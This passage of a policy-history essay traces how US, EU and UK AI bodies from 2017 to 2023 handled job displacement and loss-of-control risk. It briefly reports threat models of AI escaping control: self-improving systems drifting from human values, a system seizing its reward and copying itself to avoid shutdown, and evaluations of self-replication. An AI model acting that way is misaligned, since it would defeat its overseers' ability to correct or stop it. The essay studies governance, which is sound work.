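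The sponsors of the *Fundamentally Understanding The Usability and Realistic Evolution of Artificial Intelligence Act* (2017) gave jobs a prominent place when they presented the bill to the public. The announcement from the office of Senator Maria Cantwell, its Democratic sponsor, put changes to the workforce first among four areas of concern. The U.S. House of Representatives' text of the bill, however, put investment or competitiveness first in its lists of priorities, subjects for advice and subjects for study, with workforce questions second in each.

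The bill would have created an advisory committee under the Department of Commerce with 19 voting members: six from industry, six from civil society, five from universities and research, and two from labour organisations. The committee would have had 540 days to report on many subjects, including whether AI would "displace or create jobs", how to find and remove bias, and whether technology was outpacing consumer protection law.

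The drafters also defined general AI as a "notional future" system at least as advanced as a person across cognitive, emotional and social behaviour. They wanted the committee to advise on the development of both general and narrow AI. The bill had no separate provision on loss of control, but its sponsors put job displacement and general AI within the remit of one committee, which is some evidence that concern about jobs did not crowd out concern about more advanced AI.

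Congress did not pass the FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act. The Senate version died in the Commerce Committee (LegiScan's *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* (2017)), and the last major action on the House version was in May 2018 (ProPublica's *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* (2017)). A bill that dealt more directly with jobs, which would have required the Department of Labor to report to Congress on AI and the workforce, also died in committee (LegiScan's *AI JOBS Act of 2018* (2018)). Most bills fail, so these failures do not show that Congress was indifferent to automation, but neither bill created an institution. The White House, not Congress, created the Select Committee on AI in May 2018 to coordinate research.

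### From the 2017 bill to the 2020 Act

Congress gave federal AI policy a legal basis through the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which it attached to the annual defence authorisation law that came into force on 1 January 2021. The official text, published by the U.S. Government Publishing Office as *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020), lists four purposes in this order: keeping the United States ahead in AI research, leading the world in trustworthy AI, preparing the workforce for AI, and coordinating civilian, defence and intelligence research.

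An earlier House version had much the same emphasis. House Science Committee Democrats' *H.R. 6216, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020) described the bill's aim as speeding up and coordinating federal investment so that the United States would lead in trustworthy AI. That version gave the advisory committee to the Department of Energy, according to Legilist's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020). In the final Act, Congress moved it to the Department of Commerce, where the sponsors of the 2017 bill had wanted theirs.

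The final wording suggests that the drafters worked from the 2017 bill. Both texts refer to streamlining government work in "health care, cybersecurity, infrastructure, and disaster recovery", with the four fields in the same order. The clauses on legal accountability and on using AI to retrain workers are also similar. Readers can trace what happened to each workforce provision in the full text of the *National AI Initiative Act* (2021) on AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. General AI appears in the last row for comparison.

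| Provision | 2017 bill | 2020 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on displaced workers | The committee advises on using AI for rapid retraining because of possible displacement | The committee advises on training and "the possible consequences of technological displacement", with more attention to disadvantaged groups |
| Study of AI's effect on jobs | A task for the advisory committee | A separate study by the National Academies, a scientific advisory body |
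| Labour organisations | Two of 19 voting seats | No reserved seats |
| Department of Labor | At least one non-voting member | No guaranteed member |
| Workforce expertise | One of five fields from which members could come | Not among the listed qualifications |
| Education | A subject for advice | An activity that the president must support |
| General AI | Defined in the bill, and a subject for advice | Not defined, but the committee advises on "progress toward" it |

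Congress thus kept displacement as a subject but dropped the guaranteed places for workers' representatives. The Act gave the National Science Foundation 90 days to commission the separate study, and required the National Academies to report by the start of 2023 on the effects of automation, new employment opportunities and gaps in the data. But the study was a one-off task, and the Act did not establish a permanent office to deal with its findings.

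The Act also required the advisory committee to set up one subcommittee, on AI in law enforcement, to consider facial recognition, bias and civil rights. It did not require a subcommittee on jobs. This suggests that, of the social concerns about AI, those related to law enforcement had the strongest support in Congress.

The workforce clauses may still have helped to win votes, but they probably did not decide the outcome. The White House said the Act had strong bipartisan support, and both parties can endorse training workers. Nobody can measure the clauses' effect, because members never voted on a version without them. But the Act was part of the defence authorisation, which Congress passes every year, and provisions inside that law need less support of their own than a separate bill would.

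### The office, the committees and the standards agency

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy established the National AI Initiative Office on 12 January 2021 (LexBlog), eight days before President Trump left office. Its legal duties were mostly administrative. It had to support two committees, act as a point of contact on federal AI work, consult the public and help agencies share what they had learned. Congress required "sufficient staff", some of them on loan from other agencies, but didn't specify how many or set a budget.

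One of the two committees, the Select Committee, had existed since 2018. The White House expanded it and made it permanent to oversee the initiative, according to FedScoop's *National AI Initiative Office launched by White House*. This gives some support to the idea that early bodies make later ones easier to build, though the 2018 committee was not created out of concern about jobs. The Act also wrote into law five lines of work from a 2019 executive order by Trump. One was building an AI workforce, and the others were research funding, access to data and computing, technical standards and cooperation with allies.

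The Commerce Department set up the National AI Advisory Committee in 2021, according to ITPro's *Commerce Department creates an artificial intelligence committee*. The committee was to advise on 13 subjects, ranging from American competitiveness to rural communities. Progress towards general AI was third on the list, and the workforce was fourth.

Congress gave the most technical work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards. NIST had to support standards for trustworthy AI and ways to test for bias, and it had two years to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. It was also allowed to support research on safety, security, control and benchmarks. Congress authorised $64 million for this work in 2021, rising to $93.7 million in 2025, or about $391 million over five years. These sums were only what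 Congress could spend, and NIST still had to obtain the money through the annual budget.

This mandate came closer than anything else in the Act to preparing officials to assess AI systems themselves. It contains no provision on job loss, wages or retraining. If it proved useful later, that would support the White House's 2016 claim that work on present risks prepares a government for more extreme ones. It would be much weaker evidence that concern about jobs enabled later policy.

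### Europe and the Global Partnership on AI

The European Commission gave jobs a larger place in its plans than Britain had. In April 2018 it announced three aims for AI. One was to prepare for social and economic change, which included helping workers through changes in the labour market. The others were to increase investment and industrial capacity and to provide an ethical and legal framework.

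This aim had little influence on the Commission's best-known advisory body. In June 2018 the Commission appointed 52 people from universities, companies and civil society to a High-Level Expert Group on AI. It asked them to write ethics guidelines and recommendations on policy and investment. A separate expert group examined how digital technology was affecting European labour markets. The White House had divided the work in a similar way in 2016.

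France and Canada proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, which became the Global Partnership on AI. It began work in June 2020 with 15 founding members, including the United States and the European Union. They committed to responsible AI based on human rights, as well as to innovation and economic growth. The members set up four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Jobs had their own group but safety did not, although the responsible AI group could take it up. This is the closest match in the period to what the "delayed" claim describes. But data governance and commercial innovation also had their own groups, so jobs was only one of several subjects that ranked above safety.

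Germany's AI observatory is the clearest example of a body founded because of AI's effects on work. The Federal Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs opened the observatory within the ministry in March 2020 to follow how AI was changing work and society, and its remit centred on the effects on workers. The federal government had promised it in its 2018 AI strategy. If the "enabled" claim were true, one would expect many bodies like this one.

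### Sorting the bodies by motive

According to their founders, concern about jobs was the main reason for creating one of these bodies and a secondary theme in most of the others. This weakens the first condition of the "enabled" claim. Headlines about robots may still have persuaded politicians that AI mattered, after which they founded bodies to promote the industry. This more modest version of the claim is plausible because Frey and Osborne's estimate was widely known by 2017. But ministers were also paying attention to forecasts of economic gain and to competition from other countries, and the founding documents give far more space to both.

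This finding also weakens the claim that treating AI as a jobs issue delayed policy on catastrophic risk. If officials designed most of these bodies to promote growth, a focus on jobs cannot by itself explain an absence of work on loss of control.

The table below classifies each body by the purpose its founders put first. Where they gave several purposes equal weight, the table uses the one that most of the body's duties served. "Jobs" covers only job loss, wages and retraining, so training more AI specialists counts as growth. "Growth" includes leadership in research, and "ethics" includes fairness, privacy and standards for trustworthy AI. NIST already existed, so its entry refers to its new mandate.

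| Main motive | Body or mandate | Year | Part played by concern about jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Germany's AI observatory | 2020 | Central |
| Growth | Britain's review of the AI industry | 2017 | Minor, with most attention to skills shortages |
| Growth | Office for AI, Britain | 2018 | Minor, as part of one strand of work |
| Growth | AI Council, Britain | 2018 | Minor |
| Growth | Select Committee on AI, United States | 2018 | None beyond hoped-for job creation |
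| Growth | National AI Initiative Office, United States | 2021 | Secondary, through the Act's third purpose |
| Growth | National AI Advisory Committee, United States | 2021 | Secondary, as one of 13 subjects |
| Ethics | Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, Britain | 2018 | Minor |
| Ethics | EU High-Level Expert Group on AI | 2018 | Secondary |
| Ethics | Global Partnership on AI | 2020 | Substantial, with one of four working groups |
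| Ethics | NIST's mandate on AI | 2021 | None |
| Security | None of these bodies | – | – |

Several of these classifications are disputable. British ministers also promoted the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation as a way to attract AI businesses, so it could be classified under growth. So could the EU expert group, which had to advise on investment as well as ethics, and NIST's mandate, because the Act as a whole put American leadership first. The Global Partnership on AI is the hardest to classify. Someone who gave more weight to its working groups than to its founding statement could call it a mixed case, with jobs as one of several motives.

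The security row is empty partly because the table leaves out defence bodies. Including them would add several entries to that row, such as the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. Jobs would then be an even less common motive.

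## 2017–2022: how these bodies handled loss-of-control risk

Concern about jobs was a minor motive for most of the early AI bodies, but it could still have crowded out other subjects. The best test is how members and officials responded when loss of control came up. They should have turned to employment if the jobs question displaced it, or cited timing or probability if they were deferring it. In the British and European cases below, they mostly deferred it, until the British government gave its Office for AI a duty to assess the risk in 2021.

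### The House of Lords committee

On 29 June 2017 the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament, appointed a committee to consider the economic, ethical and social implications of AI. Its 13 members heard 57 witnesses and received 223 written submissions. They visited the London AI company DeepMind and a Cambridge centre that studies the opportunities and risks of AI over the coming decades. A data science firm taught them to program a neural network.

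The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published *AI in the UK* in April 2018. Its members had discussed both a world without work and machines far more intelligent than people, and thought many of the hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". They believed the real risks were "far more mundane", though still pressing. They limited almost all of the report to narrow AI, meaning systems that perform specific tasks, because there had been "little to no progress" towards general AI.

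The committee deferred the question of superintelligence and, in the same sentence, set aside the most extreme forecast about jobs, much as the White House had labelled the end of work "speculative" in 2016. But it took less extreme job losses seriously, calling for significant government investment in skills and expecting retraining to become "a lifelong necessity".

The committee said less about how people might keep control of AI systems. Its main concern about systems that malfunctioned or made harmful mistakes was legal liability, and it asked the Law Commission, an official body that reviews the law, to clarify who would be liable. The committee's chapter on risks also covered criminal misuse and autonomous weapons. It thought regulation specific to AI was "not appropriate at this stage" and that existing regulators should deal with AI in their own sectors.

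The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence knew of work by people who worried about catastrophe, so ignorance doesn't explain this. It cited a report on malicious uses of AI from organisations including Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, but used it to support a point about automated phishing emails. It also drew on a study of the history of AI forecasts published by the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder of work on global catastrophic risks.

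The committee cited only one source for its statement about general AI, a written submission from the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge. British experience also gave it good reason to distrust bold predictions. The committee's history of the field included a 1973 official review that cast doubt on whether general-purpose AI was achievable in the twentieth century, and a £350 million computing programme in the 1980s that failed to make British firms more competitive.

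Slow progress in the past was still weak evidence about the next few years. Google researchers published the transformer, the design underlying ChatGPT, in the same month that the Lords appointed the committee. The committee also urged Britain to look beyond deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, and to invest in less researched areas of AI. Diversifying was sensible, but deep learning led to ChatGPT. The advice fits the later finding in the report sponsored by Tony Blair and William Hague that Britain had relied on institutions where neural networks were out of favour. Such a technical misjudgement could have delayed policy even if nobody had worried about jobs.

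A writer for The Entrepreneurs Network, a British think tank, thought the committee should have kept an open mind about the long term, and suggested that its members talk to a fellow peer, the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had co-founded the Cambridge existential risk centre. The writer recalled that Lord Kelvin had ruled out heavier-than-air flight eight years before the Wright brothers achieved it, and that Lord Rutherford had dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933. Kelvin's and Rutherford's mistakes are a reason to distrust confident denials, but they don't make general AI any more likely by a particular date.

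The committee recommended that the government convene a global summit on international norms for AI. That looks prescient, though the committee had in mind norms for AI in general, whereas the summit Rishi Sunak held more than five years later was on the dangers of advanced systems.

### The European draft guidelines

Eight months after the Lords reported, a European expert group put loss of control into an official draft. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, or AI HLEG, published its draft ethics guidelines on 18 December 2018. The draft listed five "critical concerns":

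- identifying people without their consent
- AI systems that people could mistake for humans
- scoring citizens on their behaviour or character
- lethal autonomous weapons
- "potential longer-term concerns"

The list did not include unemployment, and the Commission had a separate group for labour markets, so the jobs question was not taking space from other topics.

Under the fifth heading, the group gave three examples of developments that seemed very distant: conscious machines, machines capable of moral judgement, and general AI that improves itself without supervision. A footnote clearly described one way the last could lead to loss of control. A general AI system might build a more powerful successor, which might build another. Over many redesigns, the system could "lose alignment with human values, even if its designers carefully implemented them", because nothing would guarantee that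 its goals stayed the same.

AI HLEG argued for acting on loss-of-control risks because the harm could in some cases be very high, though it accepted that the probability might be very low. It proposed keeping these risks under consideration and investing in research to reduce uncertainty about them. It also warned that the passage was "highly controversial" among its members, who could not agree how much of a concern the risks were, and asked the public for views.

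The philosopher Thomas Metzinger of the University of Mainz was among the members who wrote the passage, according to Klöver and Fanta in *No red lines*. CSER, the Cambridge existential risk centre, reported that its co-founder Jaan Tallinn was one of the group's 52 members and that two of its researchers had contributed advice. Their involvement doesn't show what any of the three thought of the passage, but it is strong evidence that the group had met people who took extreme risks seriously.

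The consultation closed on 1 February 2019 with more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018). The final guidelines, published on 8 April, kept only a short paragraph on long-term concerns. According to a footnote, some members saw strong AI, artificial consciousness and superintelligence as possible long-term risks, while "many others consider this unrealistic".

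Metzinger complained in a newspaper article that the substance on long-term risks in the European Commission's ethics guidelines "has been destroyed", though he still considered the guidelines the best in the world on the subject. Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician, had helped him prepare text for the guidelines, but none of it got into the final version. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), Haggstrom quoted the article and shared Metzinger's disappointment.

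### Who objected in Brussels

Klöver and Fanta interviewed members of the expert group and found two disputes. In the first, the group had asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, to propose "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Their proposals included autonomous weapons, citizen scoring and covert AI systems. Metzinger said industry representatives pressed to have the term removed from the document, and it was removed. Companies and their lobbying associations held 26 of the 52 seats, while only four members were experts in ethics.

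In the second dispute, over long-term risks, the reported opposition came from other academics. Klöver and Fanta write that the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in the document. They quote neither and draw heavily on Metzinger, who lost the argument, so the alleged threat needs better evidence. The footnote in the final guidelines is stronger evidence, and it confirms that many members found the scenarios unrealistic, which is an objection about probability. Nobody in these accounts argued that the group should concentrate on employment.

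Metzinger and his colleagues may have made the risk easier to reject by grouping self-improving AI with conscious machines. A member who thought machine consciousness was fantasy could easily have dismissed the whole passage. But a system doesn't need to be conscious to escape human control. It only needs to be capable and to pursue the wrong objective, a point Nate Soares had already made to the White House in 2016.

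The draft also contained a more practical version of the control problem, and these accounts describe no comparable dispute over it. AI HLEG wanted systems with more autonomy to face more testing and stricter governance. It also wanted assurance that they would "continue to behave as intended when feedback signals become sparser", meaning when people correct them less often. CSER listed human oversight and technical robustness among the final guidelines' seven requirements. The final guidelines therefore kept the idea that people should be able to control AI systems, but lost most of the discussion of systems powerful enough to resist control.

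The loss had limited direct effect, because the guidelines were voluntary and a panel of outside experts could not create an office or hire staff. But the group's next task was to advise the Commission on how to regulate AI and distribute research funds, and the EU had by then announced €20 billion of investment. If the members had agreed on the draft's request for resources to study long-term risks, they could have repeated it in their advice on research funding.

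### Jobs and long-term risk on the same list

Some of the people most concerned about catastrophe also advised governments to deal with job losses. In advice to a United Nations panel on digital cooperation, CSER listed labour displacement first among potential harms from AI, before unpredictable weapons and stronger totalitarian rule. It thought the long-term disruption "could dwarf other concerns", but wanted governments to address near-term and long-term challenges "in tandem" because decisions about the first would affect the options for the second.

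Congress took a similar approach, at least formally, when it put both general AI and the workforce on the National AI Advisory Committee's list of subjects. But this did not give any American office a duty to deal with loss of control.

These lists are modest evidence that attention to jobs didn't displace attention to loss-of-control risk, because they show that people could raise both subjects with a government without choosing between them. They don't show how officials divided their time afterwards, and a long list can leave every item without priority.

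### Britain's 2021 strategy

The British government went further in September 2021 with its *National AI Strategy*, a ten-year plan to make Britain "a global AI superpower". Its three parts covered investing in AI, spreading its benefits across regions and industries, and governing it. The Office for AI published it, and the ministers for business and for digital policy signed the foreword.

Near the beginning, the government explained why it was wary of predictions. Since the 1950s, it wrote, periods of excitement had given way to "AI winters" as promised breakthroughs remained "about 20 years away". The Lords committee had drawn on much the same history before setting general AI aside. The government instead wrote that general AI might seem like science fiction, but concern about systems whose goals differ from people's was "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field". It linked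 to a 2016 *MIT Technology Review* article whose writers said in the headline that they were worried about existential risk from AI.

The government immediately qualified this by saying that its "first focus" was on the economic and social effects of existing systems. But it took "the firm stance" that it was critical to watch how the technology developed, to take the possibility of general AI seriously, and to steer AI in a "peaceful, human-aligned direction".

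The government returned to the subject in a later section with the strategy's best-known sentence, saying it took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, along with the unforeseeable changes this would mean for Britain and the world. "Non-aligned" means pursuing goals that conflict with human ones. In the same section, the government discussed present dangers such as deepfakes, disinformation from authoritarian governments and attacks on critical infrastructure. It also mentioned risks "inherent in unsafe future versions of the technology itself", so its concerns went beyond misuse.

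Like the White House in 2016, the UK Government put present systems first, but it attached several tasks to the longer-term risk. The commitments most relevant to catastrophic risk were these:

| Commitment | Who was responsible | Timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate processes across government to assess long-term AI safety and risks | Office for AI | None given |
| Monitor progress in AI in "a more precise and timely" way | The government as a whole | None given |
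| Set up medium-term and long-term horizon scanning on AI safety | Nobody named | Within six months |
| Work with security bodies, defence and leading researchers on preventing catastrophic risks | Nobody named | Twelve months and beyond |
| Consider both narrow and more general AI as a top-level security issue | Central government, with the national security agencies | None given |

Horizon scanning means looking systematically for early signs of developments that could matter later. The strategy's commitment to monitor progress resembles the in-house measurement that Whittlestone and Clark proposed the same year. The resemblance doesn't prove that their proposal influenced the strategy, which was much vaguer about who would do the measuring.

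The strategy also does not identify who pressed for the passages on general AI. The government credited the AI Council with a central role in gathering evidence, including through a survey with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The Council's roadmap, published that January, had called for a national strategy that could adapt to future technological disruption. A Council member, an official or an outside researcher could have proposed the wording. If it came through the Council, a body created to promote the AI industry helped bring loss of control into policy. This would support the idea that early AI bodies were useful later, but it would be little evidence that concern about jobs helped.

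The strategy devoted far more space to the shortage of AI specialists than to workers AI might replace. The government reported that 69 percent of vacancies in the field were hard to fill, and promised new visa routes, doctoral places and skills courses. Ministers took up loss of control in a document about growth, where unemployment was not a main concern. That fits the view that growth policy had more influence than the automation framing, whether that influence was good or bad.

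### An office with a duty but no known testers

Of these cases, the Office for AI's new task comes closest to ownership of the risk. It gave a named office a written duty concerning long-term risk from AI, which the government said in the same section included non-aligned general AI. But the Office only had to coordinate an assessment, which falls short of a full duty to deal with the risk. The strategy named no owner for the separate commitment to work on preventing catastrophe, and it did not give the Office power to inspect a model or stop a company from releasing one.

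The government was also unsure whether it had the necessary expertise. It said the assessment of long-term risks would include "evaluating technical expertise in government and the value of research infrastructure". Infrastructure mattered because testing large models requires powerful computers as well as people who know how to use them. An evaluation would have been a sensible first step towards a testing team, but by planning one the government also acknowledged that the Office could not start testing right away.

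The rest of the Office's work required different skills. It was responsible for delivering the whole strategy, served as the AI Council's secretariat, and had agreed to work with the education department on training. In 2021 it published research on the labour market for AI specialists, including vacancies and the diversity of firms' staff. This research is the closest British evidence for the "delayed" claim, which describes an AI office that knew about labour markets when it needed to know about models. But the research was about employers who couldn't find enough engineers, and a government that only wanted to promote its AI industry would also have had good reason to commission it.

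There is little public evidence of what happened next. Four months after the strategy came out, the Office still had no settled budget for the coming year. The government had promised a white paper on AI regulation for early 2022, but officials later said it would come that summer. The horizon-scanning function was due by about March. No evaluation of the government's expertise, and no report from the horizon scanners, is known to have been published before the end of 2022. Some of this work involved the national security agencies, so officials may have done it without publishing anything.

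If they did, it had little visible effect on the government's readiness. Blair and Hague were arguing for reform in their report and had reason to stress official failures, but their account of advisers being surprised by ChatGPT is hard to reconcile with a working system for monitoring AI progress.

This evidence suggests that before ChatGPT, Britain had some responsibility for managing the risk but lacked the expertise to do it. That contradicts the part of the "delayed" claim about no office being responsible, at least for Britain after September 2021, but supports the part about missing experts. It doesn't support the explanation that treating AI as a jobs issue caused the delay. The Lords committee and the European experts who objected gave reasons based on how likely general AI was, and the British government took up the risk while it was focused on growth.

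The "enabled" claim also has some support. Because the Office for AI already existed, ministers needed only one sentence to make it responsible for assessing long-term risks. Hiring people who could test advanced models would have taken longer, and only 14 months passed between the strategy and the release of ChatGPT.

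## 2023: what Britain's AI safety taskforce took from existing offices

At the end of 2022 the Office for AI had a duty to coordinate an assessment of long-term AI risk, but the British government had no team known to be capable of testing an advanced model. It gained one in 2023. Ministers announced a taskforce in March, in the summer gave it the job of testing models, and in November turned it into the world's first AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The "enabled" claim holds in Britain only if this team drew on the older AI bodies.

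### January to November

One of the first warnings about AI that MPs heard in 2023 came from a researcher known for her work on jobs. Maike Osborne, an Oxford professor of machine learning, had published the 47 percent estimate with Carl Benedikt Frey under the name Michael Osborne. She also co-directed a programme on technology and employment, according to Exeter College, Oxford's *Fellow in Engineering Science Professor Maike Osborne speaks on the governance of*. On 25 January, she and Oxford doctoral student Michael Cohen gave evidence to a House of Commons committee that was starting hearings on AI governance.

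The Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) records Cohen's warning that AI able to outdo people at almost any task "could kill everyone". He said developers train AI systems with rewards, much as people train dogs with treats. A dog that finds the treat cupboard no longer has to do what its owner wants. Similarly, a system much smarter than people might seize control of its own reward, then use all the energy it could get to stop anyone from taking that control away. Osborne endorsed everything Cohen had said. When an MP asked about this "bleak scenario", Osborne called it realistic and compared it to the danger people had posed to the dodo, but did not think that AI as capable as people was an immediate prospect.

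So Osborne's expertise on automation did not stop him from taking loss of control seriously. Stephen Metcalfe, an MP at the hearing, reacted differently. He had founded a parliamentary group on AI in 2016 because he feared that AI would replace his constituents at work, but six or seven years later he had "not really seen any impact". When Cohen described a system copying itself to another machine before anyone could unplug it, Metcalfe called the scenario unrealistic and asked to move on. Having seen one alarming forecast fail, he may have been quicker to doubt another. But he objected because he found the scenario implausible, not because he thought jobs mattered more. SCL's *Science, Innovation and Technology Committee issues interim report on governance AI* lists both an "employment challenge" and an "existential challenge" among those the MPs went on to identify.

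In March the government published its long-delayed white paper on AI regulation, which promised a "pro-innovation approach". The government planned to rely on existing regulators and help them work together, much as the Lords committee had advised in 2018. This left the existing gap in regulation of general-purpose models, which belong to no single sector.

The government also announced the taskforce in March, in an update to its foreign and defence policy. The taskforce focused on foundation models, which developers train on very large amounts of data and can adapt to many tasks. In April the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, gave it £100 million. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, the money was for computing infrastructure and for buying AI for public services, to give Britain "sovereign" capabilities. The government also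 wanted the taskforce to make Britain a "standard bearer for AI safety", but safety was one aim among several. At this point the taskforce was much like the growth-focused bodies of 2018.

In May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic at 10 Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), they discussed economic opportunities until he surprised them by asking about the risks. Each agreed to let the government examine new models before release. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute's origin to this meeting. But the taskforce already existed, so the meeting more likely changed its purpose than created it.

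Sunak's government named the technology investor Ian Hogarth as the taskforce's chair in June. On 7 September it renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce, whose mission was to build a research team to evaluate risks from the most advanced models. At the Bletchley Park summit on 1 and 2 November, 28 countries signed a declaration on those risks, and nine companies agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before release. Sunak then made the taskforce a longer-term body, the AI Safety Institute.

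### What the taskforce inherited

In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) called itself "a start-up inside government". Legally it was an ordinary part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which the government had created early that year. The taskforce therefore didn't have to wait for Parliament to create a new public body. DSIT's top civil servant answered for the taskforce's spending, the Treasury applied its usual controls, and ministers were accountable to Parliament.

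The clearest link with an older AI body is Sam Cannicott, who led the Office for AI and had previously been a deputy director at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. His team at the Office was responsible for the white paper and was also "working on establishing" the taskforce, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's 2023 profile, *Sam Cannicott*. People from older AI bodies did help to set up the new one, so the "enabled" claim passes its minimum test in Britain. But the government had founded the Office for AI mainly to promote growth and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation mainly to deal with ethics, so Cannicott's career is not evidence that earlier concern about jobs helped.

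Some of the taskforce's other senior officials had experience of working on emergencies. Its director, Ollie Ilott, came from Sunak's private office and had earlier run a COVID-19 strategy team and worked on Brexit legislation. The head of safety, Nate Burnikell, had worked on COVID-19, supply chains and a scheme to house Ukrainian refugees, according to the UK government's *Nate Burnikell*. The government modelled the taskforce on its COVID-19 vaccine unit. Officials may have learned as much about setting up such a team quickly from the pandemic as from any AI office.

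DSIT's existing AI officials were more useful for diplomacy. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) includes testimony given the week after the summit by Matt Clifford, who had represented Sunak in preparing it. He praised the "extraordinary talent base in DSIT focused on AI", which he had noticed on arriving ten weeks earlier. He admitted to "a tiny bit of bias", and he was praising their work with other governments rather than any ability to test models. But organising the first summit of its kind within months would have been harder without officials who already knew the subject.

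The taskforce also needed powerful computers, and No 10 Data Science, the prime minister's data team, helped its researchers get access to them to train finished models further and to study how models work internally. In the March Budget the government had promised £900 million for public computing, including a supercomputer and a national AI research resource. Hogarth (2023), in *Frontier AI Taskforce*, reports that the taskforce helped DSIT and the University of Bristol set up Isambard-AI, a machine for that national resource.

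The taskforce's ideas are harder to trace than its staff or computers. In December 2022 the AI Council, an advisory committee, drafted a memo titled *The UK Large Language Models opportunity*, which urged ministers to build a national capability in large language models. The council warned that Britain might otherwise depend on foreign companies and be more exposed to hostile states. It did not mention job losses or loss of control over AI.

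In April 2023 the AI Council's members followed the December memo with a longer briefing, *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023), which set out seven functions for a national capability. The first was a "proving ground" for rigorous tests of what models could and could not do. This time the members did mention job losses, as one of several possible harms, and proposed retraining. They also offered the taskforce their contacts and preparatory work. Ministers had already announced the taskforce by then, so only the December memo could have helped to bring it about, and we don't know whether it did. But a body created to promote the AI industry had asked for government testing of models several months before testing became the taskforce's main job.

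### What came from outside

The most important new element was probably the chair's direct access to the prime minister. Hogarth reported jointly to Sunak and to the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, whereas the Office for AI had reported to directors in two departments. A chair who can go to the prime minister is better placed to get a quick decision on pay, recruitment or access to a company's models. Hogarth also brought knowledge of the industry and a conflict of interest, since he had been an early investor in Anthropic. He sold his stake after joining.

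The researchers were new to government too. Some had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft or the AI safety organisations Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Yarin Gal, an Oxford specialist in machine learning, became research director but kept his university post. David Krueger of Cambridge helped plan the research before the summit. Jade Leung joined from OpenAI in October and had earlier spent almost three years at the Centre for the Governance of AI, according to UKTN's *Former OpenAI lead named AI advisor to prime minister* (2025).

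The taskforce also relied on partners, and had 11 by the end of October. One was ARC Evals, a non-profit that had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test whether their systems could copy themselves and adapt without human help. Others included the security firm Trail of Bits and the research organisation RAND.

The "enabled" claim depends heavily on where these people and organisations came from. Laboratories, universities and non-profits had built up this expertise, and several of the non-profits worked specifically on extreme risks. Nothing in the taskforce's reports connects them with a government programme on automation. The taskforce could apparently have hired the same researchers and worked with the same partners even if no labour ministry had ever worried about automation.

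### The end of two advisory bodies

Ministers appointed a new advisory board for the taskforce rather than using the AI Council. The first seven members included the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the safety researcher Paul Christiano, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ and the deputy national security adviser. None of the seven is on the membership list in the minutes of the AI Council's last meeting (AI Council, 2023).

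That meeting was on 21 June, three days after the government announced Hogarth's appointment. Donelan's stand-in, Chloe Smith, thanked the members, and an official said that DSIT wanted a more flexible way of taking advice on technology. Members also discussed AI safety research, and suggested connecting different disciplines, improving public understanding and influencing AI systems before they reached the market.

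The government announced the decision on 7 July. The official reason, given in the UK government's *AI Council* (2023), was that members' terms, of up to three years, were ending. It also said that DSIT would set up a wider group of advisers, which former members could join. A minister, Paul Scully, repeated the explanation in October (Scully (2023), in *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce*). The government had already promised in its March white paper to review the Council's role. Macon-Cooney and colleagues had recommended dissolving it, though there's no evidence that their advice decided the matter. Ministers can renew terms, so the official reason doesn't fully explain why they let the Council end that summer.

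The board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation officially closed on 9 September, two days after the taskforce published its first progress report. Computer Weekly's *UK government quietly disbands data ethics advisory board* reports that the government made no public announcement. DSIT again referred to fixed terms and a broader pool of experts. A former member, speaking anonymously, said the board could have continued. Its interim chair, the Cambridge professor Neil Lawrence, told Recorded Future News that he had "strong suspicions" about the closure and that "there was no conversation with me" before the decision. The Centre's staff continued working without the board.

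The anonymous former member also described years of neglect. The board had dealt with four prime ministers and seven secretaries of state since late 2018, and the government "weren't invested in what we were doing". The Office for AI was also "struggling to gain any traction". This account comes from one person with reason to feel aggrieved, but it suggests that AI institutions may have been weak for reasons unrelated to jobs, because ministers changed too often and too few of them cared.

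### Counting expertise in years

When Hogarth arrived in June, DSIT had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, with three years of experience in the field. Eleven weeks later, the taskforce's researchers had more than 50 years of experience between them. *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024) later described this total as the institute's "core KPI", or main performance measure. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) gave the number of researchers instead.

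| Date | Combined years of frontier AI experience | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 3 | 1 researcher in DSIT |
| September 2023 | More than 50 | – |
| October 2023 | 150 | – |
| Early 2024 | 168 | 23 technical researchers |
| May 2024 | – | More than 30 technical researchers |
| May 2026 | – | About 100 employees of all kinds |

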